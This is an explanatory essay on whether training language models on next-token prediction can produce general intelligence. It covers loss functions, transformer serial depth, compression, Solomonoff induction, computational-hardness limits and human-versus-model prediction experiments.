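# Can next-token prediction amount to general intelligence, and do transformers compute enough for it?

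## What is being claimed, and what is being denied?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. The basic exercise in its training is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing. Almost all large language models in use today are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. As these models have come to write software and prove theorems, researchers have disagreed about what this training can lead to. Some argue that predicting text well enough requires whatever abilities went into writing it, so a good enough predictor would be generally intelligent. Others object that a transformer performs only a limited number of steps in sequence for each prediction, and that training may fail to produce a general method for solving a problem even when the network could carry one out.

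### Tokens, prediction and loss

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257. Vocabularies and datasets have grown since. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a training run of 33 trillion tokens for the larger model, V4-Pro.

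At every position in a text the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Training then looks up the token that really came next and charges a penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The average penalty over a text of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

Loss = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all T positions. For example, a text might begin "Water boils at" and continue with the tokens "100", "degrees" and "Celsius". If a model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the penalties are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 0.77. If the model gave "Celsius" a probability of only 0.01, the penalty for that token would be 4.61 and the loss would rise to 1.84. Spreading the probability evenly over 50,257 tokens gives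 a penalty of 10.8 at every position.

Training lowers the loss by making many small adjustments to the network's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine what it computes. On ordinary text the loss cannot reach zero, because a writer could often have continued in more than one way. A perfect predictor here means one that gives every possible continuation its true probability, even though it can't always predict the next token with certainty.

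The model produces text one token at a time. A sampling procedure picks a token according to the model's probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the model processes the longer text to get probabilities for the next token. Models built for reasoning write many intermediate tokens this way, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratch pad whose contents go back through all the layers of the network.

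### How a transformer arrives at one prediction

The network first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position in the text. This step is called the embedding. The vector has 7,168 numbers in V4-Pro and, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the same number in Kimi K3, another large open model from China. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard form, set out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a layer has two parts.

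Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the network computes three others: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at position j by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products, which gives a score sᵢⱼ (divided by a constant to keep it in range). It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

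Position i receives an average of the values from all the positions it can draw on, weighted by these proportions. At the word "degrees" in the example, a trained network might put much of the weight on "boils" and "100".

The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero (in the simplest version), and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts of the layer add their result to the vector that came in, so earlier information remains unless an addition cancels it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each vocabulary entry. One run through all the layers is called a single pass.

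The designers choose the number of layers, L, before training, and it stays the same for a one-line question and for a book. V4-Pro has 61 layers and Kimi K3 has 93. Looped transformers, which send vectors through the same layers several times before emitting a token, are an exception. Kahn reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used this method for part of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its extent. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So such a model may be somewhat deeper than its number of distinct layers suggests but, by his account, not by much.

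Another rule that matters for the dispute is that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In training, the network predicts every token of a passage in the same pass, so without this restriction it could copy each answer from the next position.

These rules limit where information can flow. A number that layer 40 computes at the seventh token can affect layers 41 and above at that token and all later ones, but it cannot affect layer 3 at any token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) draws the layers from bottom to top and the tokens from left to right. In that diagram, a path inside the network can go up or to the right but never down. In a standard transformer, each move to the right also goes up a layer, because attention uses only the output of the layer below. A path therefore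 crosses at most L layers, however long the text is.

The bottom layers can build on what the top layer has worked out only through the tokens the model emits, one at a time. Each chosen token enters the next pass at the bottom, so all L layers are available again. But one token out of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas a vector of 7,168 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds about 115,000 bits.

### Total work and serial depth

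Arguments about whether transformers compute "enough" often conflate two quantities. Total work is the number of arithmetic operations in a computation. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but enough processors working in parallel can do it in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Extra processors don't speed up playing out a game move by move, unless someone finds a shortcut, because working out the position after move 40 requires the position after move 39.

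A transformer does many operations per token, but relatively few in sequence. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, plus a term for attention that grows with the length of the text. A model with 100 billion weights thus does roughly 200 billion operations per token before attention. Their formula for the size of a plain transformer (12 × layers × vector width squared) gives about that many weights for 100 layers and a width of 9,100. Attention over a text of 10,000 tokens would then add some 18 billion operations. Each layer does about two billion operations, most of them in parallel, and the 100 layers run one after another. Other designs might have a few hundred layers at most.

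Kimi K3 comes close to this case. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, but the network uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, and it is these active weights that count for the estimate. That makes about 208 billion operations in 93 layers. (The match is imperfect, since 69 of the layers use a recurrent form of attention, which adds some depth per layer.)

Each layer takes more than one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted elementary operations instead, breaking every sum into rounds of pairwise additions, and arrived at an upper bound of 11,662 successive steps for the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, which has 27 billion weights. Even by this count, the model performs tens of billions of operations in fewer than twelve thousand successive steps. A thousand-token prompt multiplies the work by about a thousand but leaves the number of layers unchanged.

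The loss is a poor gauge of depth. When Kaplan and colleagues held the number of weights fixed and varied the shape of the network, a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Those models had at most 1.5 billion weights, so the figure may not carry over to current ones, but it suggests that most tokens of web text need few dependent steps. An average over all tokens could hide a small number that a model predicts correctly only with the extra layers, and those tokens presumably matter to someone who cares about general intelligence.

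### What would count as general intelligence

Researchers have no agreed definition. A well-known one comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wrote in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave it a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ ranges over all environments a computer could simulate, V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure is a theoretical definition, unsuited to testing real agents directly.

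This definition deliberately sets no limits on resources such as time. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) calls adding them "either superfluous, or wrong". On this view, a network's shallowness counts against its intelligence only if it makes the network fail in some environments.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparison with people. A system qualifies if it at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its cognitive skills and its level in each. The paper scores systems on ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total, including on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, mathematics, long-term memory storage, vision, hearing and speed. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model in the psychology of intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored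 57%, and both scored zero on long-term memory storage. These scores illustrate how the scale works, but they are out of date as a measure of the field because newer models have replaced GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The scale has weaknesses too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody has established that a test item measures the same property in a machine as in a person, or that memory, tools and prompting are comparable. The scale also covers more than this dispute needs, since a text-only model would lose marks for vision and hearing however well it could think.

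The question about prediction needs only a narrower working definition of general intelligence, which is competence across the intellectual tasks that a well-educated adult can do or learn to do, including unfamiliar tasks and tasks that take many dependent steps. The system may write any number of intermediate tokens. This allowance matters because whether a single pass meets the definition is a separate question from whether a model running in a loop does.

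### Three claims

"Next-token prediction can amount to general intelligence" bundles together three claims, and people who reject it do not always reject the same one.

The objective claim is that perfect prediction of human text would require general ability. It concerns an ideal predictor and a body of text, so its truth does not depend on anything about transformers. The expressivity claim is that some setting of a transformer's weights would carry out the necessary computation. The learnability claim is that training on available data finds such a setting.

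Suppose a textbook prints a hard problem followed by its answer, with no working. A perfect predictor has to give the right answer a high probability, so in effect it has to solve the problem. If the solution takes more dependent steps than one pass through the network allows, no setting of the weights will do that reliably. The objective claim then holds but the expressivity claim fails, at least for a single pass. Now suppose the training text consists only of form letters. Predicting them perfectly takes very little computation, even if the same network with other weights could run elaborate algorithms. In this case the network is expressive, but the objective doesn't require it to be.

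Multiplication shows how expressivity can hold without learnability. A model trained on products of numbers up to five digits might learn the schoolbook method, or it might learn a patchwork of rules that works only up to five digits. Both may have the same loss on those examples, but testing the model on ten-digit numbers would distinguish them. Kolaitis and Sengupta list theorems showing that a transformer with unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. These theorems establish that suitable weights exist. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such results to the behavior of trained models "a central challenge".

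A model could also learn general abilities that prediction did not require. Developers now follow the prediction stage with further training that rewards correct solutions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this as a separate incentive on the chain of thought. If the decisive abilities came from this later training, a generally intelligent system would still produce one token at a time, but it would not support the claim about the prediction objective.

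The expressivity claim needs the most care because it depends on whether the candidate is a single pass through the transformer or the loop in which each emitted token starts a new pass. Critics who cite the fixed number of layers usually mean a single pass, and circuit complexity, the theory of what shallow parallel computations can do, makes their point precise. Defenders usually mean the loop, so both can be right. Steven Byrnes objected in 2020 that general intelligence may need a kind of processing that transformers lack, and defenders would have to answer that objection for the loop as well.

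The claims are not fully independent, however. If training produces a model that reliably performs a task, then a transformer of that size is expressive enough for the task with that many tokens. But when a trained model gets a long calculation wrong, it may have too few layers, or training may have failed to find weights that would work, and the wrong answer alone does not show which.

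## Why would predicting text well take general intelligence?

The case for prediction begins with a property of the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that at some point in a text the next token is "Celsius" with probability 0.7 and "Fahrenheit" with probability 0.3. A model that gives exactly those probabilities incurs an average penalty of 0.61. A model that hedges at 0.5 each incurs 0.69, and an overconfident one, at 0.9 and 0.1, incurs 0.76. No pair of numbers does better than 0.7 and 0.3. In general, if p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's, the average penalty splits into two parts:

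Average penalty = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is the entropy, the uncertainty in the text itself. No model can reduce it. The second, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses the same split for whole sequences.

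The true probabilities depend on everything that came earlier in the text. If the passage has British spellings, perhaps 95% of such passages continue with "Celsius". A model that ignores spelling and still gives "Celsius" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.40 on them, while a model that uses the spelling can reduce that to 0.20. Anything else that bears on the next token can also lower the loss, whether it is chemistry, geography, the writer's mood or a sum three pages back. The argument is that since people write about nearly everything they think about, nearly every kind of understanding helps predict some text.

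### The process behind the text

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known form of this argument in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The conversation took place a day after GPT-4's launch, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces the culprit's name, which the model has to predict.

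If there are eight suspects, a model that has learned only that a character's name comes next gives each of them 1/8, and its penalty is 2.08. The penalty falls to 0.69 if the model splits its probability evenly between two suspects, one of them the culprit, and to 0.05 if it puts 0.95 on the right person. Getting from 2.08 to 0.05 seems to require following the plot, but a model could make some of that gain without doing so. It could learn that crime writers seldom pick the obvious suspect, or its training text may include a review that gives away the ending.

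Sutskever's general claim is that text is a projection of the world, so a network that compresses the statistics of text well enough must learn some representation of the process that produced it. His evidence included an early OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a small recurrent network, a type older than the transformer, to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favorable, although nobody had labeled the reviews. He also noted that language models trained only on text learn that red is closer to orange than to blue. In both cases, the models learned something they weren't directly trained to learn, but detecting whether a review is favorable is far short of general intelligence.

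In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the objection that a system that learns to predict what people write can at best match people. Sutskever replied that predicting a token well means you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For human writing, he said, that reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He argued that a network that had learned how these produce behavior could extrapolate to what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do.

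The extrapolation is the weak step because no such person contributed to the training text, so the loss doesn't measure whether the network's guess about them is right. The network might just as well produce what ordinary writers imagine a genius would say. Sutskever claimed only that the extrapolation should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". In the same interview, he said that general intelligence would probably take a somewhat different form from the models of the day. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he described 2026 onward as a new age of research after five years of scaling.

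New Savanna's blog post *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever on the mystical powers of artificial neural nets* (2024) raises a more radical objection, asking how a machine with access only to a stream of tokens could arrive at the reality behind them. Indirect access doesn't rule this out in general, since astronomers infer what stars are made of from only light and instrument readings. But the objection does point to a real limit, because a perfect predictor doesn't need to distinguish two states of the world that lead to exactly the same text with the same probabilities.

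### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Sutskever's reply to the imitation objection relies on a hypothetical person. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, made a stronger case using text that people could already have written. He argued that predicting a piece of text can take more intelligence than producing it.

His clearest example is a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The list is easy to make, because its writer can pick the primes first and then multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to predict the primes from it.

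There are about 1.99 × 10¹⁸ primes of 20 digits. A predictor that can recognize primes but can't factor the product can do little better than spread its probability over all of them, for a loss of log₂(1.99 × 10¹⁸), or about 61 bits. (One bit is ln 2, or 0.69, in the units used so far.) The size of the product rules out some candidates, so such a predictor should lose at most 61 bits. A predictor that can factor has two candidates left. It loses one bit if the list gives each pair in random order, and nothing if the smaller prime always comes first. Dividing the product by the first prime then gives the second. So the ability to factor reduces the loss by about 60 bits per entry, even though whoever compiled the list didn't need that ability.

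Yudkowsky did not expect any GPT to factor the product of large primes. No publicly known method could do so in a practical amount of time for primes of 300 digits. The example shows only that skill beyond the writers' own can still lower a model's loss. A list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it, works the same way, since a hash is a scrambled code that is quick to compute from the text but extremely hard to reverse.

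Everyday examples matter more because there are so many of them. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the researchers only had to write down, but a model has to predict them. News stories report events that no journalist could have foreseen. Predicting which mistakes a particular writer will make may take a better grasp of the subject than the writer has. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a character's errors without being prone to them. People may also spend hours on a passage that the model must predict in what he called "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got", so the limited depth of a single pass is already a problem for his argument.

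Daniel Reeves restated the argument in July 2026, in AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, with an example he credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and has a fever some days later. The doctors only have to record the fever, but a model that has to predict the word "fever" needs some theory of the disease. A weak model can make a partly informed guess because coughs and fevers often appear together. Reducing the loss further eventually requires knowledge of how this disease progresses, which the doctors don't have. Reeves concludes that there is no clear limit on how capable a predictor could become, but he adds that this doesn't make current models smarter than people.

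Intelligence can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, H(p), so such examples only work when the predictor has enough information about what comes next. If the fever depends on a mutation that no case history mentions, even a perfect predictor can only give the right odds. Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that hears someone make up nonsense words and gives 20% probability to the next one, "mongo". That is possible only if the earlier words, or whatever else the predictor has read about the speaker, carry enough information about the choice. The prime list avoids this problem because the product determines its factors, so the predictor only has to compute them.

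### Prediction as compression

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess an English text one letter at a time and counted how many guesses each letter took. From the counts he estimated that, with 100 letters of context, English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If all 27 symbols (the alphabet and the space) were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits. The estimate is lower because his subjects used what they knew of spelling, grammar and the world to predict the next letter.

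Shannon tied prediction to compression in 1948. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a slice as wide as its probability. In the boiling water example, "100" had probability 0.5, so the coder moves to a slice of width 0.5. "Degrees" takes 80% of that slice, which leaves a width of 0.4, and "Celsius" takes a quarter of the new slice, which leaves 0.1. Any number inside the last slice identifies all three tokens, and writing down such a number takes about −log₂(0.1) = 3.3 bits, plus at most two. A decoder running the same model can then recover the tokens. The 3.3 bits are the sum of the three penalties (2.30) in different units, so a lower loss on a text means a shorter compressed file.

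Some researchers therefore proposed compression as a test of intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea from Matthew Mahoney's 1999 proposal to the Hutter Prize of 2006, which pays for better compression of Wikipedia. Sutskever also took up the idea, telling Huang that compressing data really well means extracting "all the hidden secrets which exist in it". The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports on a later talk in which he used compression to explain learning from unlabeled data.

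Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the idea with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also compressed pictures and recorded speech better than formats designed for the purpose. It reduced fragments of photographs to 48.0% of their size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. Chinchilla's figures here are from the paper's table of results, while its abstract gives 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech. The breadth apparently came from large, varied training, since small transformers that the team trained on Wikipedia alone inflated the photographs to almost twice their size or more.

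So training on text had produced a fairly general ability to pick up patterns from a short stretch of unfamiliar data. Still, a model can exploit the resemblance between neighboring pixels without reasoning. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also notes that decoding the file requires the model, so strictly the compressed size should include the model's weights. When Delétang and colleagues included them, Chinchilla's compressed version of a gigabyte of data came to more than 14,000% of the original size. Only a dataset in the terabytes would be large enough to offset the weights. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, later work has found that models that compress text better also tend to score better on other tasks. That fits Sutskever's view, but larger and better-trained models would probably do better at both even if neither caused the other.

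### The ideal predictor

The argument has a mathematical limit case, which Ray Solomonoff worked out from the 1960s on. His ideal predictor considers every predictor q that someone could write as a computer program, and combines their forecasts. Each gets a weight that halves with every additional bit of program length ℓ(q):

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x)

Here q(x) is the probability that program q gives to the sequence x. The preference for short programs is the same as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. As the sequence gets longer, programs that have predicted it well come to outweigh those that have predicted it badly.

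The sum S(x) can't be smaller than any one of its terms, which leads directly to a guarantee:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side is Solomonoff's total penalty in bits, and the right side is any other program's penalty plus that program's length. Suppose the best predictor of a text is a program of 10,000 bits. The penalty for Solomonoff's predictor is then at most 10,000 bits higher, however long the text is. Over a million tokens, that is at most a hundredth of a bit per token. Li and Teng give a similar bound for squared error. If a process μ generates the data and its shortest program has length K(μ), the total squared error of the predictions stays below a constant times K(μ), even over an infinite sequence.

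If a computer could in principle simulate the writers of a text and the world they describe, this predictor eventually predicts the text about as well as anything could. It would have to factor numbers and follow plots wherever that helped predict the text, and in this sense perfect prediction takes general ability.

But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. For any predictor of binary sequences that a computer can run, a second program can run a copy of that predictor and at each step output whichever digit it rates less likely. The predictor never gives the correct digit of the resulting sequence a probability above 50%, so its total error grows without limit. Solomonoff's predictor has a finite total error on the same sequence, because a finite program generated the sequence. His predictor therefore differs from every predictor that a computer can run. Real systems can only approximate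 it, and on standard assumptions in cryptography, predictors with limited computing time can't predict some simply generated sequences well.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate the ideal predictor. They generated training sequences with universal Turing machines, which can run any program, to expose the networks to a very wide range of computable patterns. Their results suggested that such data can teach a network general strategies for prediction. In 2026, several of the same researchers included this work in a broader account of learning as compression, but the account did not settle what happens when a network only comes close to the ideal.

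Li and Teng took up that question in October 2026. Suppose a predictor's expected loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the best possible. Averaged over all the processes that might generate the data, in proportion to their weights, its extra squared error is then at most 0.69η. For a single process the extra error can reach the order of η · 2^K(μ), which is enormous for anything complicated. Their construction is simple. Imagine an opening that turns up in one sequence in a million. A predictor could replace its next 1,000 predictions after that opening with coin flips and raise its expected loss by no more than 0.001 bits. On a task that always starts with that opening, all 1,000 predictions would be worthless. (Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they say they checked.)

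The theorem covers what a low loss permits, not what training tends to produce. Still, it exposes a gap in the popular version of the argument: even if perfect prediction requires an ability, good prediction may not. For example, in a training run of 33 trillion tokens like V4-Pro's, learning to factor in order to predict 1,000 entries in a list of primes would lower the average loss by about two billionths of a bit per token.

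### From a hard task to a capable system

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection under Yudkowsky's post the day after it appeared. He agreed that learning to predict text need not stop at human level, but he rejected Yudkowsky's claim that the GPTs' training task is harder than being a human, and the use of that difficulty to forecast how they would think. He argued that brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would mean understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood, which people don't come near. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, and we learn little about them from the fact that the task is impossible. Both brains and networks have to use limited resources where they reduce error most efficiently, so what they become depends on those limits and on their architecture.

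Yudkowsky answered in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he had been responding only to the argument that systems trained on human text can't get smarter than the text. His examples refute that argument, as Kulveit conceded, but they don't support a forecast.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, illustrated the point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move before you play. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the time. If training produces a player that does no better, the difficulty of perfect play is irrelevant to what that player can do.

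Christiano also asked how much of a predictor's useful thinking is copied from people. A model can directly predict how a news story will turn out, or it can predict the words of someone reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. He thought that, in the limit, a predictor would be intelligent in its own right and gain little from copying. But he expected AI to transform the world well before it reached that limit, so how much the systems that matter gain from copying would remain an empirical question.

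A forum user called titotal proposed a case where the imitation objection seems right. Suppose a future GPT is trained on every chess game between humans and none involving computers. Predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves takes a brilliant understanding of chess, but a program that plays those moves will lose to Stockfish, a chess engine built to win. Another user, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records named the winner before listing the moves, he argued, prompting a good enough predictor with "white wins" could produce superhuman play. The prompt would probably help, but it is unclear whether it would help that much, because the training text contains no games at Stockfish's level. How far a predictor can surpass the people who wrote its training text depends on what the text records. A game record consists mostly of the players'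 own decisions, while case histories and experiments also record how diseases and molecules behave, which doctors and chemists can write down without understanding it.

Later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that its title is about what GPTs are, while its argument concerns only the task they train on. Scott Alexander centered a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on that distinction, in response to people who dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors. He writes that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a math problem is thinking about math. He adds a closer parallel from predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. Under that theory, people are predictors in much the same sense as language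 models, and nobody concludes that people don't really think.

His example from inside a network comes from researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares that number with the line width by an operation that amounts to rotating the curve. Line breaks are tokens, so this is next-token prediction, but the network does it by counting and comparing rather than by looking up which token usually follows which.

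Alexander's distinction refutes the argument that a next-token predictor can't be intelligent because it only predicts tokens, but it equally weakens the opposite argument. If the training objective doesn't determine how a network works inside, it can't by itself guarantee that the network has learned a general method rather than many narrow ones. The line-break circuit, for example, is elegant, but it performs only the narrow task of counting characters.

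## Does training on prediction produce the ability that perfect prediction needs?

A trained network can predict less accurately than a perfect predictor because the right probabilities take more computation than any practical predictor has. It can also get them wrong when it could easily compute them, because training produced a simpler method that achieves most of the possible reduction in loss.

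### Text that is easy to check but hard to predict

At Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, studied texts that a computer can check quickly but can't predict quickly. (An autoregressive model is one that builds up the probability of a text from next-symbol probabilities, as language models do.) Their example is a collection of logic puzzles, each followed by a solution. A puzzle is a formula whose variables can be true (1) or false (0), such as:

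(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

A solution is a string of digits, one per variable, that makes the formula true. The string 1101 works here because setting A₁ to 1 satisfies both brackets. Checking a proposed solution is quick even for a very long formula, since a program only has to fill in the values and go through the brackets once.

In this collection, all solutions to a given formula are equally likely. To predict the first digit correctly, a model therefore has to give 1 a probability equal to the share of solutions that begin with 1. If A₁ is 1, the other three variables can take any of their eight combinations. If A₁ is 0, then A₄ must be 0, and A₂ can be 1 only if A₃ is, which leaves 0000, 0010 and 0110. So eight of the 11 solutions begin with 1, and the correct probability is 8/11, or about 0.73.

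Four true-or-false variables allow only 16 combinations, but 100 allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰. No known method is fast on every formula, even for just deciding whether a solution exists. This problem, called satisfiability, is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Lin and colleagues used this difficulty to show a limit on predictors. A program can quickly turn any formula into a second formula that always has a solution, but has one beginning with 1 only if the original formula has a solution. It can do this by adding a new variable at the front. If the new variable is 1, the other variables must solve the original formula, and if it is 0, they must all be 0 too. For the formula above, this gives 12 solutions, of which 11 begin with 1, so the correct probability of a 1 is 11/12. If the original formula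 had no solution, the string of zeros would be the only solution to the second, and the probability of a 1 would be zero. A predictor that could always distinguish a probability of zero from a larger one would therefore solve the satisfiability problem in a single prediction.

Their theorems assume that no fast method for NP-complete problems exists, even with a moderately large table of precomputed hints (formally, that NP is not contained in P/poly). A network's weights are such a table, so the limit holds no matter how much data and computing time went into training. If the model's size and its time per prediction both grow at most polynomially with the length of the text, it can't give nonzero probability to exactly the valid texts, let alone match the true probabilities to within any constant factor. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related theorem about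 filtering. If P ≠ NP, there is an efficient language model and a quick check such that no efficient next-token predictor can produce exactly the model's outputs that pass the check.

Adding layers would not remove this limit, because it is a limit on total computation rather than on the number of sequential steps. But it applies to the hardest formulas as they get longer, and Lin and colleagues did not know whether most other kinds of easily checked text have the same problem. People can't solve the hardest formulas either, but they can write formulas they couldn't solve if they choose a solution first and then add only brackets that it satisfies, as the compiler of the prime list chose the primes first. A model can do the same if it is allowed to write hidden symbols before the visible text, and the paper proves that this makes autoregressive models considerably more powerful. Choosing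 the solution first doesn't help a model solve a formula that someone else has written.

### What a limited predictor learns instead

If a model can't work out the solutions, their digits look partly random to it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate what such a model can learn from what it must treat as noise. Among all models that run within a fixed limit on computation, the method selects the one with the smallest total of two numbers: the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to encode the data with its help. For the selected model, the first number is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Both depend on the limit, so text that is noise under one limit can have learnable structure under another.

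A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program that expands a secret seed into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and then predict the string perfectly, but one with limited time finds nothing to learn. The string therefore has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbors, is just as short a program but gives a very different result. An ideal predictor needs only the rule, because it can run the rule forward any number of steps. A predictor without enough compute for the simulation does better by learning which patterns recur, such as gliders, small shapes that travel across the grid, and how they move and interact. Its model then contains concepts that aren't in the program that generated the data.

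A network with limited computing time may have to find useful abstractions that a predictor with unlimited time would never need. Considering only the ideal predictor overlooks this point in favor of Sutskever's argument. But by the same reasoning, the network can't learn structure from a text if finding it takes more computation than the network has, as with the factors in the prime list.

The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve from a training run and the loss at the end of training. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. On a file of random passwords, the loss soon stops falling, so the area is small even though the final loss is high.

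Using such estimates, Finzi and colleagues found that epiplexity correlated with how well models did on tasks unlike their training data. They use epiplexity to explain why training on text carries over to other tasks more broadly than training on images. They also changed the order in which models predicted the same data. With some orders, models had a higher training loss but learned more structure and did better on unfamiliar tasks, so a lower loss doesn't always mean that a model has learned more. Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task, and they warn that a high value doesn't guarantee generalization.

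### Better than people at prediction

If a low loss were enough for general intelligence, a model that predicts text better than people should at least come close to them in other ways. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which 60 people guessed web text one token at a time, seeing the correct token after each guess. The players' average accuracy over 18,530 guesses was 29%. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, got 56% on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, which is about 1,400 times smaller, beat every player.

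Practice didn't help much. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and scored only between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. But the gap may also have shrunk because this filter removed rare names, which models know better than people do.

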